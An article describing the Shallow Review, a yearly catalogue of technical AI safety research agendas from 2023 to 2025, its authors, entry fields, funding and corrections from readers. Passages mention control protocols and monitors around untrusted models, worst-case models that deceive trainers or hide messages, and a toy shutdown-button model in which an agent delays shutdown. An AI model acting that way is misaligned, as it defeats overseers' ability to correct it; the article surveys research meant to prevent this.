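# The "Shallow Review" of technical AI safety, 2023 to 2025

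## What the Shallow Review is and why it was started

The Shallow Review is a yearly catalogue of research in technical AI safety, the study of how to keep very capable AI systems from causing large unintended harms. Three editions have appeared, in November 2023, December 2024 and December 2025. Each edition divides the field into dozens of research agendas and briefly describes what each agenda's researchers are attempting, why they expect it to help, who they are and what they published that year.

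The Shallow Review appears on LessWrong, a public forum for essays and argument about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site where approved members discuss alignment research. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. On both sites, readers can comment on a post and its authors can keep editing it, so much of the checking happens after publication.

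*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses the word "shallow" to warn readers that its authors are not specialists in almost any of the work they describe and spent only about two hours on each entry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues, allowed about one hour per entry. A commenter on the first edition, who had written opinionated assessments of other people's agendas about three times, estimated that each took something like 100 hours. Two hours is enough to find the papers, the names and the proponents' description of their work, but rarely enough to judge whether a proof holds or an experiment was sound.

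### The authors and Arb Research

Gavin Leech, who posts as "technicalities", has worked on every edition. Leech has a doctorate in AI from Bristol, although the Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit, lists the doctorate's topics as epidemiology, metascience and machine learning. Leech and Stag produced the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), much of it written in the first person by Leech. The 2024 byline adds Stephen McAleese, jordine and David Mathers, whom Leech had thanked for comments the year before. The 2025 byline includes Tomáš Gavenčiak and lenz, an independent AI governance researcher in Metro Manila.

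Gavenčiak had already appeared in the first edition, where two entries name him as a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group, with which Leech often works. The compilers belong to the small field they review. In 2023, Leech disclosed past work with another of the listed teams and a grant from a funder that also paid for several listed projects. The compilers' closeness to the field gets them answers from researchers, but it also makes them more likely to have heard of some work than other work.

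Arb Research, a consultancy that Leech founded with Misha Yagudin, produces the review. It takes commissions in areas including forecasting, data collection and research on AI risk. The review is a side product of this very small firm. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, a copy of the firm's own project page, lists 37 completed projects for 2025, most of them private, and a staff equivalent to 4.8 full-time people.

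### What an entry records

The Shallow Review lists research agendas. Arb Research describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations. An agenda can group people who use similar methods, have similar aims, or simply follow the same leaders and work with each other.

Each entry has a fixed set of fields. One is the theory of change, the steps by which success in the research should lead to safer AI. Another is FTE (full-time equivalent), the review's rough estimate of how many people work on the agenda, counting two half-time researchers as one. A third, outputs, lists the papers and posts the agenda produced in the year covered.

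A 2023 entry on "externalised reasoning oversight" at the AI company Anthropic shows how the fields work together. The summary describes training language models to print their actual reasoning in English, then penalising reasoning that looks dangerous or discarding the models that produce it. The theory of change is that a model forced to think out loud cannot easily plan a deception, because an overseer can read the plan first. The entry names two researchers and lists two outputs. Both outputs concern faithfulness, meaning whether the printed reasoning is the reasoning the model really used. If it is not, the theory of change fails. The FTE field contains a question mark, and the resources field contains only the word "large".

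Much of the catalogue is precise about ideas but vague about quantities. For example, Leech gave "1??" as the headcount for one plan to make AI systems prove that their actions are safe. The numbers are still needed because the list puts giant companies and lone researchers side by side, and Leech offered headcount and funding as a reasonable proxy for telling them apart. In 2023, the entry for Steven Byrnes's work on the brain circuitry behind human social instincts listed one full-time equivalent, while the entry for "prosaic alignment", the everyday work of improving models by adjusting their outputs in training, listed about 1,000.

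Agendas are hard to define and separate. Leech remarked that prosaic alignment was not really an agenda at all. Some agendas are a team with a plan, while others are a technique used by thousands of people who don't think of themselves as a group. An organisation can also appear under several agendas at once. Two 2023 entries each list the whole $5.3 million annual budget of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, so adding up the budgets would count that money twice. Agendas also change over time. By 2025, reading a model's reasoning had grown from one company's project into its own agenda, "chain of thought monitoring", with 17 outputs and researchers from several companies.

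The unit also favours work that is publicly presented as AI safety. Leech's only test for including work in the first edition was having heard of it and knowing that at least one person had recently been doing it. Leech did not look for the "notable amount" of relevant research by ordinary laboratories and academics who do not describe it as alignment. A group with a name, a launch post and a stated plan easily passes this test, while a university team that improves the robustness of neural networks without presenting its work as a response to AI risk probably does not. The 2025 edition drew on a much wider search, but still concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind on which someone can already write a paper.

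Leech deliberately left governance and advocacy out of the 2023 review, reasoning that such work gets attention by its nature. Leech had first planned to list only alignment research, but people who saw the plan pointed out that this would exclude most of what the field does, including testing models for dangerous abilities, so Leech widened the scope to technical safety.

### Why the authors started it

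The first edition opens by arguing that nobody can improve how a field divides its money and people without knowing how it divides them now. Leech thought the existing maps of alignment research were mostly too old to help. Leech also wrote that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that nothing preserved its knowledge of itself. Researchers lacked a shared record of what everyone was doing and why, which projects had ended, and which had only changed their names.

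When Leech entered the field about five years earlier, people described it as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers did not yet agree on basic questions and methods. Leech wrote that the active research agendas had since changed completely, unless they were described very vaguely.

Renaming makes the field harder to follow. Debate is a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the truth. The first edition listed it as inactive, with a note that it now had other names. Two editions later, the review lists six outputs for an agenda called "Debate". A newcomer who searched for the term in 2023 might have concluded that the idea had been abandoned.

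Leech and Stag wanted the review to help people find out what became of an exciting idea from a conference, who else is working on a new insight, or roughly how many people work on a line of research. They called the document "unreadably long" and meant for readers to search it. By 2025 the authors had put more weight on orienting new researchers by showing them their options and the standing criticisms of each. They had also stopped collecting funding figures, which weakens the original argument because the latest edition no longer shows how the field divides its money.

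### Earlier maps

The closest predecessor in form was the *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, a yearly series by the pseudonymous writer Larks, who surveyed the research to compare organisations as places to donate. The series had stopped by the time Leech and Stag began, and they did not try to replace its charity comparison. They suggested that donors give to funds whose staff specialise in such choices. They hoped to help direct researchers' working years at least as much as money.

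A second predecessor, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), appeared only a year before the first Shallow Review. Thomas and Eli wrote it in response to the same complaint, that there was no good account of who was doing what. They spent about 75 hours on it, and Thomas wrote most of it during a summer research programme. Its summary table has 24 rows, nearly all of them organisations, academic groups or named researchers, with columns for the problem each one addresses, its current approach and its size. The total time works out to roughly three hours a row, somewhat more than Arb later spent on an entry.

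The larger difference is that Thomas and Eli gave at least one opinion after each summary, often with a probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, studies how to prevent futures with vast amounts of suffering. Thomas put the chance of the main scenario below 1 percent and concluded that the problem was not worth prioritising, while Eli's figure was closer to 5 percent. The 2023 Shallow Review's entry on the same researchers gives an estimate of 15 full-time staff, an income figure and a one-sentence statement of purpose. The entry has no probability, and its field for critiques is empty.

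A review that gives verdicts tells a newcomer what an informed person thinks, but the verdicts depend on that person's whole outlook, so a reader with a different outlook has to redo the assessment. The Shallow Review mostly links to other people's criticism instead, so an agenda that nobody has criticized can look sounder than it is. It isn't neutral either. Leech admitted that even a dump of links is "plenty subjective", and one of the 2023 categories is called "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions". The 2023 edition also included a short editorial, and by 2025 Leech's opinions were long enough for a separate essay, *AI in 2025*.

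By November 2023, the 2022 map by Thomas and Eli was out of date for several groups. It listed Conjecture, a London company, as working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on automating alignment research. The 2023 Shallow Review describes Conjecture as building AI that imitates human reasoning. The map listed Redwood as working on interpretability and on training against adversarial examples. In the 2023 review, Redwood's main entries were about protocols for using models that might be working against their owners, and "Redwood interp?" was listed as dead. Most of the staff of a third group, Ought, had moved to a new organisation. Leech's complaint about old maps was fair, and it applies equally to each edition of the Shallow Review.

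### Catalogue and expert synthesis

Governments and scientific bodies also commission surveys of AI safety, for a different purpose. The best known is the International AI Safety Report. According to Alistair Knott's *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, the thirty countries at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 commissioned it to inform a later summit in Paris, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as lead author. Shorter updates followed, including one on technical safeguards and risk management, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which came out three weeks before the third Shallow Review. A new full edition was published in February 2026.

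A report of this kind summarizes what is known about how capable the systems are, what harm they might do and how well the safeguards work. Experts in each subject write it, and experts nominated by governments comment on the drafts. The Singapore Consensus, which researchers first drew up after a meeting in Singapore in 2025, sets out research priorities that its contributors could all support.

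The Shallow Review describes the work people are doing, which doesn't require agreement about which assumptions are right. Its 2025 edition lists iterative alignment, the newer name for prosaic alignment, whose theory of change assumes that models will not readily deceive their trainers. It also lists control, which assumes that early powerful systems are already trying to subvert safety measures. A panel advising ministers would have to say which assumption is more likely, but Arb Research can include both without choosing between them. For the same reason, a project with one researcher and an unusual theory can have an entry next to a method that the whole industry uses.

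The Shallow Review is only lightly checked. The 2025 team asked ten friends in AI safety to read a draft of about 80 pages, then asked fifty technical researchers for a quick look at the parts they knew best. Stephen Casper, whom the 2025 edition thanks for help, is also an author of the November 2025 update to the international report, so the two kinds of survey draw on some of the same people. In 2023 Leech guessed that the published list still contained more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to point them out. In keeping with that limited confidence, the 2025 edition says one purpose of the catalogue is to help readers find out whom to ask "for actual information".

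## The 2023 edition: a first list and its corrections

Gavin Leech and Stag compiled the first list in November 2023, without funding. They worked from public documents and, where possible, private correspondence, and included any active agenda that Leech knew of. Leech guessed that the list was a couple of months out of date and admitted that nobody, including the two of them, had read all of the material behind it.

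Leech thanked 26 people for comments, and about half of them also appear by name in the entries. So the person best able to spot a mistake about an agenda was often someone working on it. That helps with facts but probably less with criticism. One exception is FOCAL, a group that studies game theory for AI systems, which submitted the criticism that its own theory of change was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

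Leech left out governance, advocacy, secret research, and academic work whose authors don't describe it as alignment, but regretted that excluding governance also meant losing some technical work useful to policy, such as forecasting, monitoring of computing power, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Leech expected more than ten errors in the work the list did cover.

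### Five groups and a graveyard

The main list has about 55 entries. Leech sorted most of them into four groups by what the researchers are trying to do:

- **Understand existing models** covers how a trained model behaves, what it computes internally and how it came to learn what it learned. Tests for dangerous abilities belong here, and so does mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct a network's algorithms piece by piece.
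- **Control the thing** covers ways to change a model's behaviour predictably, by training its outputs, editing its internals, catching deception or teaching it human values.
- **Make AI solve it** covers the use of models to supervise other models or to do alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team, with perhaps 30 people and about $100 million of computing power, wanted to be ready to align an automated researcher of human ability.
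- **Theory** covers mathematical and conceptual work on what an agent is, how agents might cooperate, and how to keep a superintelligent one willing to accept correction. Leech remarked that this "used to be all we could do".

A fifth group holds organisations that pursue many lines of work, which Leech found awkward for a list arranged by topic. It includes the alignment team at Google DeepMind (about 40 people), several safety teams at Anthropic (perhaps 60), and Apollo (14), which tests models for deception. Apollo also appears under capability tests, red-teaming and mechanistic interpretability. Activation engineering, altering a model's internal signals while it runs, has two entries, one as a way to understand models and one as a way to control them. They list the same outputs, with headcounts of about 15 and about 20. One commenter suggested merging them in the next edition.

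An appendix called the graveyard lists agendas that seemed to have stopped. Many have a question mark or an arrow to a successor. For instance, Leech drew an arrow from "impact measures", which penalise an AI system's side effects, to "power aversion", which discourages systems from gaining more power than they need. Leech wrote that "oracle AI", the idea of a system that only answers questions, was more absorbed than abandoned, since nearly all work on language models now falls under it.

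Outsiders can't easily tell whether a line of research has stopped. In the main list, Leech had doubted that anyone was still working on reverse engineering models by hand. A former trainee of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, replied that this work made up three quarters of the output from Nanda's recent trainees. Leech agreed at once and changed the text to "alive and well", citing three papers.

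### One entry in full

The entry for Timaeus, a small research organisation, has nearly every field filled in. The summary describes building tools to detect, locate and interpret phase transitions, which are abrupt changes during training in what a network has learned. The work draws on statistical physics, developmental biology and singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour.

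Its theory of change is that when structure forms inside a network, it may leave traces in the course of training. Researchers could use those traces to find the structure and work out how it operates, and eventually automate the process. They could then catch deceptive tendencies as they form, which matters because, on this view, intervening after training may be hopeless.

The entry names four people: Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden. It lists two outputs, one on phase transitions and one on degeneracy in singular models. It also points to Pythia, a set of language models from the research group EleutherAI, and links to three critiques, one by people on the project. Leech listed the outputs without their results, so the entry doesn't show whether anyone had yet found a phase transition that mattered for safety.

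The last fields list 10 FTEs, $145,000 in resources, and funding from Manifund, a platform for donating to individual projects. That is $14,500 per full-time worker, far too little to cover the full cost of employing them. Either some of them had other income or the figure covers only part of the project's money. The entry doesn't indicate which, and readers who divide resources by FTEs for other entries will run into the same problem.

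### The unscored criteria

Nearly every full entry has a row between funders and resources that reads "Trustworthy command, closure, opsec, common good, alignment mindset", followed by a question mark. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed these criteria for judging whether a project could be trusted to develop it. A project meets them if its leaders are trustworthy, it can keep dangerous findings private, its security is good, it is committed to the common good, and its staff take seriously the ways alignment could fail.

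Leech called the row "Chekhov's evaluation", after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act must later go off, though the review never carries out the evaluation. Leech wrote that the row was meant to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other, not to insult anyone. The reminder is fair, but the criteria suit a company training powerful models far better than a lone theorist, and giving both a question mark hides that difference.

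### A thousand people on one line

The largest headcount in the list by far is about 1,000 FTEs for prosaic alignment, a category the 2024 edition renamed. Leech put two tildes in front of the number to show how rough it was. The other headcounts in the main list add up to roughly 500, though some people are counted twice and many fields are blank. An estimate of the field's size based on the 2023 list therefore depends mostly on whether it includes this one guess.

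It was also the entry for which Leech had to supply the reasoning. The work includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Leech set out the assumptions the approach seemed to need, for example that progress would be fairly smooth and that deceiving trainers would be hard for models without practice. Leech labelled the theory of change a "steelman", meaning the best case an outsider could make for it. The theory was that developers can see some of the ways training goes too far and correct for them. According to an early version of the entry, none of the companies listed had stated this theory. Leech later credited the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope with a good statement of a related view.

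### Leech's editorial

In a short editorial before the entries, Leech judged that the big laboratories were relying heavily on scalable oversight, the attempt to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Leech thought this would work only if capabilities did not jump suddenly and models did not learn wrong lessons that nobody could undo. A large enough jump would leave no time to test a supervision method before it was needed.

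Leech also described what the field was doing in practice, without coordination. Researchers would combine a dozen partial methods that worked on systems below human level, and hope that together they would be enough. These methods included human feedback, edits to model internals, confinement, careful choice of training data and some automated alignment research, along with a safety culture that would slow things down. On this account, most entries in the list are components rather than complete plans.

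Leech suggested with low confidence that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough researchers already. MATS, which trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors, worked well on average but was short of funds. Leech welcomed the philosophers and mathematicians joining the field, but expected opportunists too, now that alignment was famous enough for Barack Obama to be "sort of talking about it".

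The 2023 edition claimed that the live agendas had changed completely in five years, but its own list gives reasons to doubt "completely". Leech described researchers at CHAI, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, as "still" working on reward learning, and many of the arrows in the graveyard point to live work under a new name. In a footnote, Leech exempted very broad descriptions of research from the claim and proposed checking again in 2028, expecting a couple of the 2023 agendas to survive until then.

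### Corrections from the people listed

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, chose the post for the site's curated selection and wrote that overviews like it should come out every few months. Researchers on the list began correcting it.

Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment. Kosoy wrote that it had about two full-time employees, plus another major contributor, rather than the three to six employees listed, and that two funders were missing. Thomas Kwa objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was wrongly listed as a funder of one of Kwa's projects. Kwa had cut back hours there to do the work, and another fund paid for it several months later. Leech thanked both, and the entry for Kosoy's agenda now gives the lower headcount and the missing funders. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic pointed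 out a misspelt surname.

Victor Levoso, an independent interpretability researcher, was surprised to read of a $68,000 grant from the funder Lightspeed, which had turned Levoso down. Stag had found the figure in a published list of recommendations, and Leech had heard that a partner organisation posted the list too early. About a week later, Lightspeed told Levoso that a grant was coming after all, because the donor Jaan Tallinn had put in more money. That made the published figure partly right soon after Levoso first complained about it. Such numbers are hard to keep accurate, even with a public source.

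Zach Stein-Perlman noticed that the list omitted work on surrounding an untrusted model with filters, monitors and weaker trusted models, so that an attempt to take over is more likely to fail or be caught. Leech added it as "safety scaffolds". The list already included Redwood Research for testing how well such protections work against a deliberately misaligned model, and a Redwood employee replied that the testing and the protections were parts of one method. Stein-Perlman answered that they still had different uses, since developers use the testing to find out whether a deployment is safe and the protections to make it safer. Leech kept two entries and noted that Redwood conceived them as one initiative.

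A later commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* pointed out that it wrongly listed a text by Nate Soares as a critique of the Open Agency Architecture. Soares had explicitly said that he was trying to summarise the plan. This kind of error can mislead readers more than a wrong headcount, because the review mostly relies on linked texts to evaluate agendas.

### What "scalable oversight" and "prosaic" mean

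One commenter could not find iterated amplification, a well-known proposal for building a trustworthy supervisor from weaker AI systems. Leech replied that it was in the graveyard under its initials, IDA, and that people now spoke of scalable oversight or recursive reward modelling instead. The commenter answered that the three terms were not synonyms. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a highly capable model a good training signal, and iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two proposed solutions that differ in how much they rely on a human. On this reading, scalable oversight belongs under "control the thing", because its purpose is to shape what a model learns.

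The commenter had a similar complaint about "prosaic alignment". Paul Christiano coined the phrase for the alignment of prosaic AI, systems built with known techniques such as deep learning. Leech had used it for alignment methods that are themselves prosaic. Under Christiano's definition, any method for aligning a neural network qualifies, including many that Leech had put in other categories. The commenter was right about the origin, and Leech had already noted a preference for the name "blind output alignment" in the entry. But Christiano's definition would not have been a very useful category in 2023, because it would have covered most of the list.

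### The charge of LessWrong bias

Another commenter argued that game theory and the study of governance are mature sciences with many academics, and that the section on cooperation reinforced the bubble by choosing a few projects "familiar to the LessWrong crowd". The commenter also pointed to 16 university projects on safe machine learning that were missing from the list. Each had between $250,000 and $800,000 from the US National Science Foundation.

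Leech added a line about one of the suggested projects and defended leaving out the others, saying the post was already unmanageable without policy and political economy. Leech called the accusation of bias against work on society and institutions "perfectly true last year, but no longer". Of the researchers with science foundation grants, only Sharon Li seemed to Leech to be doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with the full range of human abilities.

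The commenter replied that the line between AGI safety and nearer-term safety is disputed, and that most of the abstracts looked relevant. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, had helped run the grant programme and evaluate proposals, so it was unlikely to have backed many irrelevant projects. Leech's answer about scope is a good explanation for leaving out governance, which the post openly excluded. It is a weaker explanation for leaving out the university grants, which were technical and well funded, and Leech's later judgement of their relevance is not an independent check on whether they should have been included.

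### A wiki or a deep review

Several readers wanted a resource that didn't depend on two compilers. One proposed a community wiki where researchers would describe their own agendas, but acknowledged that somebody would have to decide which projects were legitimate. Another suggested a shared document, or a directory of documents that researchers would own, with a maintainer to remind them to update. The people who run AI Plans, a site that collects agendas and invites criticism, replied that they already did this. Leech had marked the site "mostly irrelevant" in a list of the review's predecessors.

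One commenter made a more demanding proposal for an openly opinionated survey, written from one view of the alignment problem, that would describe every agenda by the assumptions it depends on. The commenter thought that alignment had plenty of viewpoints but too little convergence, and that people often could not tell whether they disagreed or were using different words. Such a survey could show which disagreements to settle first, but writing it would require a deep understanding of every agenda.

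The commenter who had written such assessments estimated that each took about 100 hours, just to state a disagreement clearly. Assessing all 55 entries would take one person 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and many of the entries would be out of date by then.

Checking a single link took one commenter an hour or two. Leech had pointed readers to "Holtman's neglected result", a paper by Koen Holtman on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown, and the commenter reconstructed its model. An agent earns 10 points for each step it works and 8 for each step it spends delaying or hastening the moment when a human presses a shutdown button. Without Holtman's remedy, the agent delays the press, extending a countdown from six steps to fourteen. The remedy is to give the agent, when the button is pressed, the points it would otherwise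 have expected to earn, so that it gains nothing by changing the timing. The commenter objected that this repeated a 2015 solution, which gave the agent no reason to keep the button working, and that a modified version would give it an incentive to press the button itself. Holtman denied this, citing the paper's simulations and proof, and said that the modification had a different purpose, but the two did not resolve their disagreement.

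Each year, LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on the previous year's posts. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023 received nominations, and ranks the Shallow Review 45th, within the top 50 that the site displays as the year's best. One reader described returning to the post to remind themselves which organisations were pursuing which agendas.

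## The 2024 edition: new labels, paid work and the charge of false progress

Leech and Stag made the first list without pay, and a later attempt to get money for it failed. For the update, Leech asked for wages in advance on Manifund and set out what the team would do at each level of funding. For $8,000, it would spend 80 hours skimming everything, reuse the old categories and rely on commenters to find mistakes. For $13,000, it would put much more effort into checking details and finding consensus, and write more editorial and synthesis. For $17,000, it would add a section on academic work and other research from outside the authors' own circle, along with a "glossy formal report" for people in policy. Leech also hoped more than half of the people covered would sign off on the result.

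Neel Nanda paid for the $8,000 version. He thought such collections help newcomers mainly by listing the areas worth thinking about, with key links, and much less by ranking them, unless the author has excellent taste. Leech had persuaded him that the old post still got enough traffic to be worth updating, but Nanda doubted that much had changed since 2023. He expected the cheap version to contain more errors than an expensive one, but thought readers would find most of them and that even an expensive version would have some.

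Austin Chen of Manifund then recommended the project to small donors. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy saw the appeal, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5,000 grant. By then the project had about $10,000, and a private donor had offered to make up the difference. Another $10,000 came later, partly for the 2025 edition. These sums total about $25,000, though it is unclear whether they include the private donor's money. In a later note on Manifund, Leech credited Stephen McAleese "and the crew" with most of the work on past editions.

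### What the authors promised and delivered

The finished review, by technicalities and colleagues, gives no figure for sign-offs. The authors wrote that they "asked some reviewers to comment on the draft" and thanked 14 people for comments. The list has more than 60 entries, most of which name several researchers, so the authors probably fell far short of half. The version for policy readers doesn't seem to have appeared. The post comes with a spreadsheet, and one of its stated purposes is to help policy people find the right experts, but it mentions no separate report.

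The 2024 edition does cover more academic work, although not in a section of its own. It has a new entry for the US National Science Foundation grants that a commenter had accused the first edition of ignoring. The entry describes the work as roughly classical safety engineering applied to AI, puts the 2024 grants at $18 million, and names Dan Hendrycks and Sharon Li. Li was the one grant holder whose work Gavin Leech had earlier thought relevant. Another new entry covers Andrew Saxe's laboratory, which uses small models to study how learning works. According to that entry, only part of this work concerns safety, and the theory of change is that somebody else will use the results to make AI safer.

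The authors started from the 2023 list. They moved agendas with no public output in 2024, including Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight, to a short separate list, and agendas known to have stopped to the graveyard. They also searched machine learning conferences and arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. They collected every post on the Alignment Forum and looked more closely at the top 100 by novelty and karma, a score based on readers' votes.

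At about an hour each, 60-odd entries would take a little less than the 80 hours in the cheapest plan. The reviewers decided what to include by "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them. The wider search should have reduced the bias towards familiar names but couldn't remove it, because the same people still judged what was relevant. They admitted that as parts of AI safety became mainstream, it was getting harder to find all the people who worked on it but didn't post on the forums.

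### Three new labels

The 2024 entries have three new labels. All of them are the authors' guesses, though some researchers later corrected theirs.

**Orthodox problems** are the problems an agenda could help with if it succeeded. The review takes them from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. Its 13 problems include the difficulty of specifying what people value (number 1), goals that stop matching the intended ones in unfamiliar situations (number 4), and a superintelligence's ability to fool human supervisors (number 7). davidad wrote the list to explain how one research programme, Safeguarded AI, would address each problem, so it suits some agendas better than others. The label for capability tests reads "none; a barometer for risk", and the one for iterative alignment says that the agenda "implicitly questions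 this framing". The review omits problem 6, about plans too complex for people to understand, and warns that its tags for three other problems, mostly outside its scope, are very uncertain.

**Target case** is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter, and **broad approach** is the kind of work it mainly involves. Both come from a grid that Richard Ngo published in *Defining alignment research* (2024). Ngo thought that people used the terms "alignment research" and "capabilities research" in a confused way, because the same work often advances both. Human feedback, for example, makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and most machine learning research is too narrow to count as either. Ngo therefore sorted research by whether its goal is to improve typical performance or prevent rare, severe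 misbehaviour, and by whether its goal is to make systems work, explain their behaviour or understand the thinking behind it.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making systems work (engineering) | Building larger models | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Making models resist deliberate attacks |
| Explaining behaviour (behaviourist science) | Studying how optimizers train models | Scalable oversight | Control |
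| Understanding the thinking behind it (cognitivist science) | Looking for high-level concepts inside models | Mechanistic interpretability | Mathematical theory of agents |

Ngo classed work near the bottom right of the grid as alignment research and work near the top left as capabilities research. The review turned the rows into "engineering", "behavioural" and "cognitive" approaches, and added "maths/philosophy" for work that supplies concepts to the others.

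The authors also renamed the average case "optimistic" and based the columns on how difficult alignment turns out to be, whereas Ngo's are based on which parts of a model's behaviour the research tries to improve. In the optimistic case, a model's printed reasoning is faithful, deceiving people without practice is hard, and dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive their trainers at the first attempt and hide messages in their outputs. The pessimistic case lies between the two.

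This can change where a piece of research belongs. Ngo placed human feedback in the pessimistic column, but the review labels iterative alignment, which includes human feedback, optimistic. Iterative alignment is the review's largest entry, and because it is also labelled engineering, it would sit in the corner that Ngo associates with capabilities research. The review doesn't conclude that it belongs with capabilities research, and that wouldn't quite follow, because the review's columns have different meanings from Ngo's.

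Some researchers disagreed with their labels. Alex Altair, who works on mathematical definitions of agency, said the "worst-case" label was "definitely" wrong and asked for "pessimistic" instead. Altair also objected to a tag for problem 9, about whether humans could take part as equals when superintelligent systems bargain over values. Altair explained that the work was meant to clarify the problems so that other agendas could solve or avoid them. The Shallow Review changed the "worst-case" label and replaced the tag with Altair's explanation.

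A commenter working on collective intelligence, the use of AI to help people coordinate, said the work targeted every level of alignment difficulty, since coordination matters more if alignment is hard. The published entry still lists the target case as optimistic. When one of the review's authors asked whether two of davidad's problems covered the whole agenda, the commenter replied that this left out some nuance.

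### Timaeus with the new labels

The 2024 Shallow Review tagged Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in networks during training, as addressing problem 4, with a pessimistic target case and a cognitive approach. These labels fit the group's theory of change reasonably well, since catching deception early matters most if a model can learn the wrong goal while its outputs still look right.

The problem tag doesn't show how the research would help, however, and two programmes that share a tag can have very different methods and standards of evidence. For problem 4, davidad proposes mathematical proof, or at least a guaranteed limit on the probability of failure, arguing that testing a model in some situations cannot rule out failure in the others. Timaeus takes measurements designed for idealized networks, applies them to real ones and checks whether the results can be interpreted.

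The 2024 entry lists four outputs, "10+?" full-time equivalents and $700,050 in publicly announced funding from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. The 2023 figure was $145,000, but the two aren't directly comparable because the new one covers two years. Public announcements are also a poor guide to other agendas' budgets. The entry for assistance games, in which an AI system learns what people want by interacting with them, lists ">$1500" for a field that includes several established academics. Anthropic's entry lists $4 billion, with the share spent on safety unknown.

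### Iterative alignment and the miscellaneous category

The 2024 Shallow Review removed Yudkowsky's unscored criteria because the point had already been made and the row was clutter. It also renamed prosaic alignment "iterative alignment", on the principle that a category's name should be one the people in it would accept. In a footnote, it accepted the previous year's correction about what Paul Christiano had meant by "prosaic".

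The 2024 Shallow Review put the headcount at more than 1,000 and still called the work a "non-agenda". It changed the label on the theory of change from "steelman" to "imputed", which makes it clearer that the reviewers supplied the theory themselves. It also added the assumption that training a model to do what people want will be enough to stop it doing what they don't want. The new label may be easier for the people covered to accept, but the description is still an outsider's account of what they must believe.

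The authors were less satisfied with the categories as a whole. They added a group called "safety by design", for attempts to avoid deep learning, and put organisations with many lines of work under "miscellaneous". The miscellaneous group has about 20 headings, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind's alignment team, Apollo and the British and American AI safety institutes. The authors wrote that "quite a lot of the juiciest work" had ended up there, which suggested that either their taxonomy or using a tree structure was wrong.

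A tree works less well when an item belongs in more than one branch. Interpretability was listed under understanding models, but the authors noted that much of it aims to control or align them. This was one reason they had no overall "alignment" category. The new labels partly solve this problem, because an entry can have several labels wherever it sits in the tree. One reader asked for a table that would fit on one screen, with the orthodox problems along one side.

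### Whether a long list gives a false impression of progress

The editorial begins by reporting a commenter's argument against publishing the review, which was that its sheer length "fools people into thinking that there's been lots of progress". The authors still thought the review was worth doing, but they warned that it was an exercise in quantity, that activity is not progress, and that readers have to consider whether the work helps.

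The authors didn't name the commenter, and the objection doesn't appear in the discussion under the 2023 edition. One reader of that edition did ask whether the field had produced even one novel proof in ten years, but the reader was questioning the research, not the effect of listing it.

The 2024 list gives the objection some support. HarmBench, a test of how well models resist attempts to make them misbehave, appears as an output in three entries, and a paper on debate between language models appears in two, so a total of the outputs counts such work more than once. The list gives only titles for most outputs, which makes a paper with a negative result look much like a breakthrough. The authors chose not to comment on quality and linked instead to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work.

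Shortening the list would make it less useful for finding obscure projects, which was one of its main purposes. The warning is therefore a reasonable reply, but it leaves the hardest part to readers, and the newcomers the review is meant to help are the least able to do it.

The editorial also explained why useful safety work might not stay useful. AI capabilities had advanced quickly in 2024. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, scores had risen from chance to the level of people with doctorates, which the editorial attributed to training done after pretraining. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 2 to 25 percent within weeks of the test's launch. The editorial warned that developers might lose safety properties that existing models seemed to have. Earlier training had involved little reinforcement learning, and models'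 printed reasoning was still at least partly faithful. The editorial also predicted that alignment tests with public questions would soon become meaningless, because developers would probably train on the questions.

The authors also saw a continuing shift from alignment towards control. One commenter thought this meant researchers were giving up on teaching AI systems human values, and doubted that anyone could control a being smarter than themselves, since control "doesn't even work on my toddler". Another thought control widened the safety margin. Control measures would give people a chance to catch a model that was only just capable of dangerous scheming, and would let researchers safely use more capable models to speed up alignment work.

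### Corrections and disputed critiques

As Nanda had predicted, a reader found a mistake. Steven Byrnes noticed that the agenda on human social instincts, listed in 2023, was missing, and he linked to a new summary of the work. The authors restored the entry, listing one full-time equivalent and a worst-case target. They could have avoided the mistake without a wider search, because they had started from the 2023 list and Byrnes had published in 2024.

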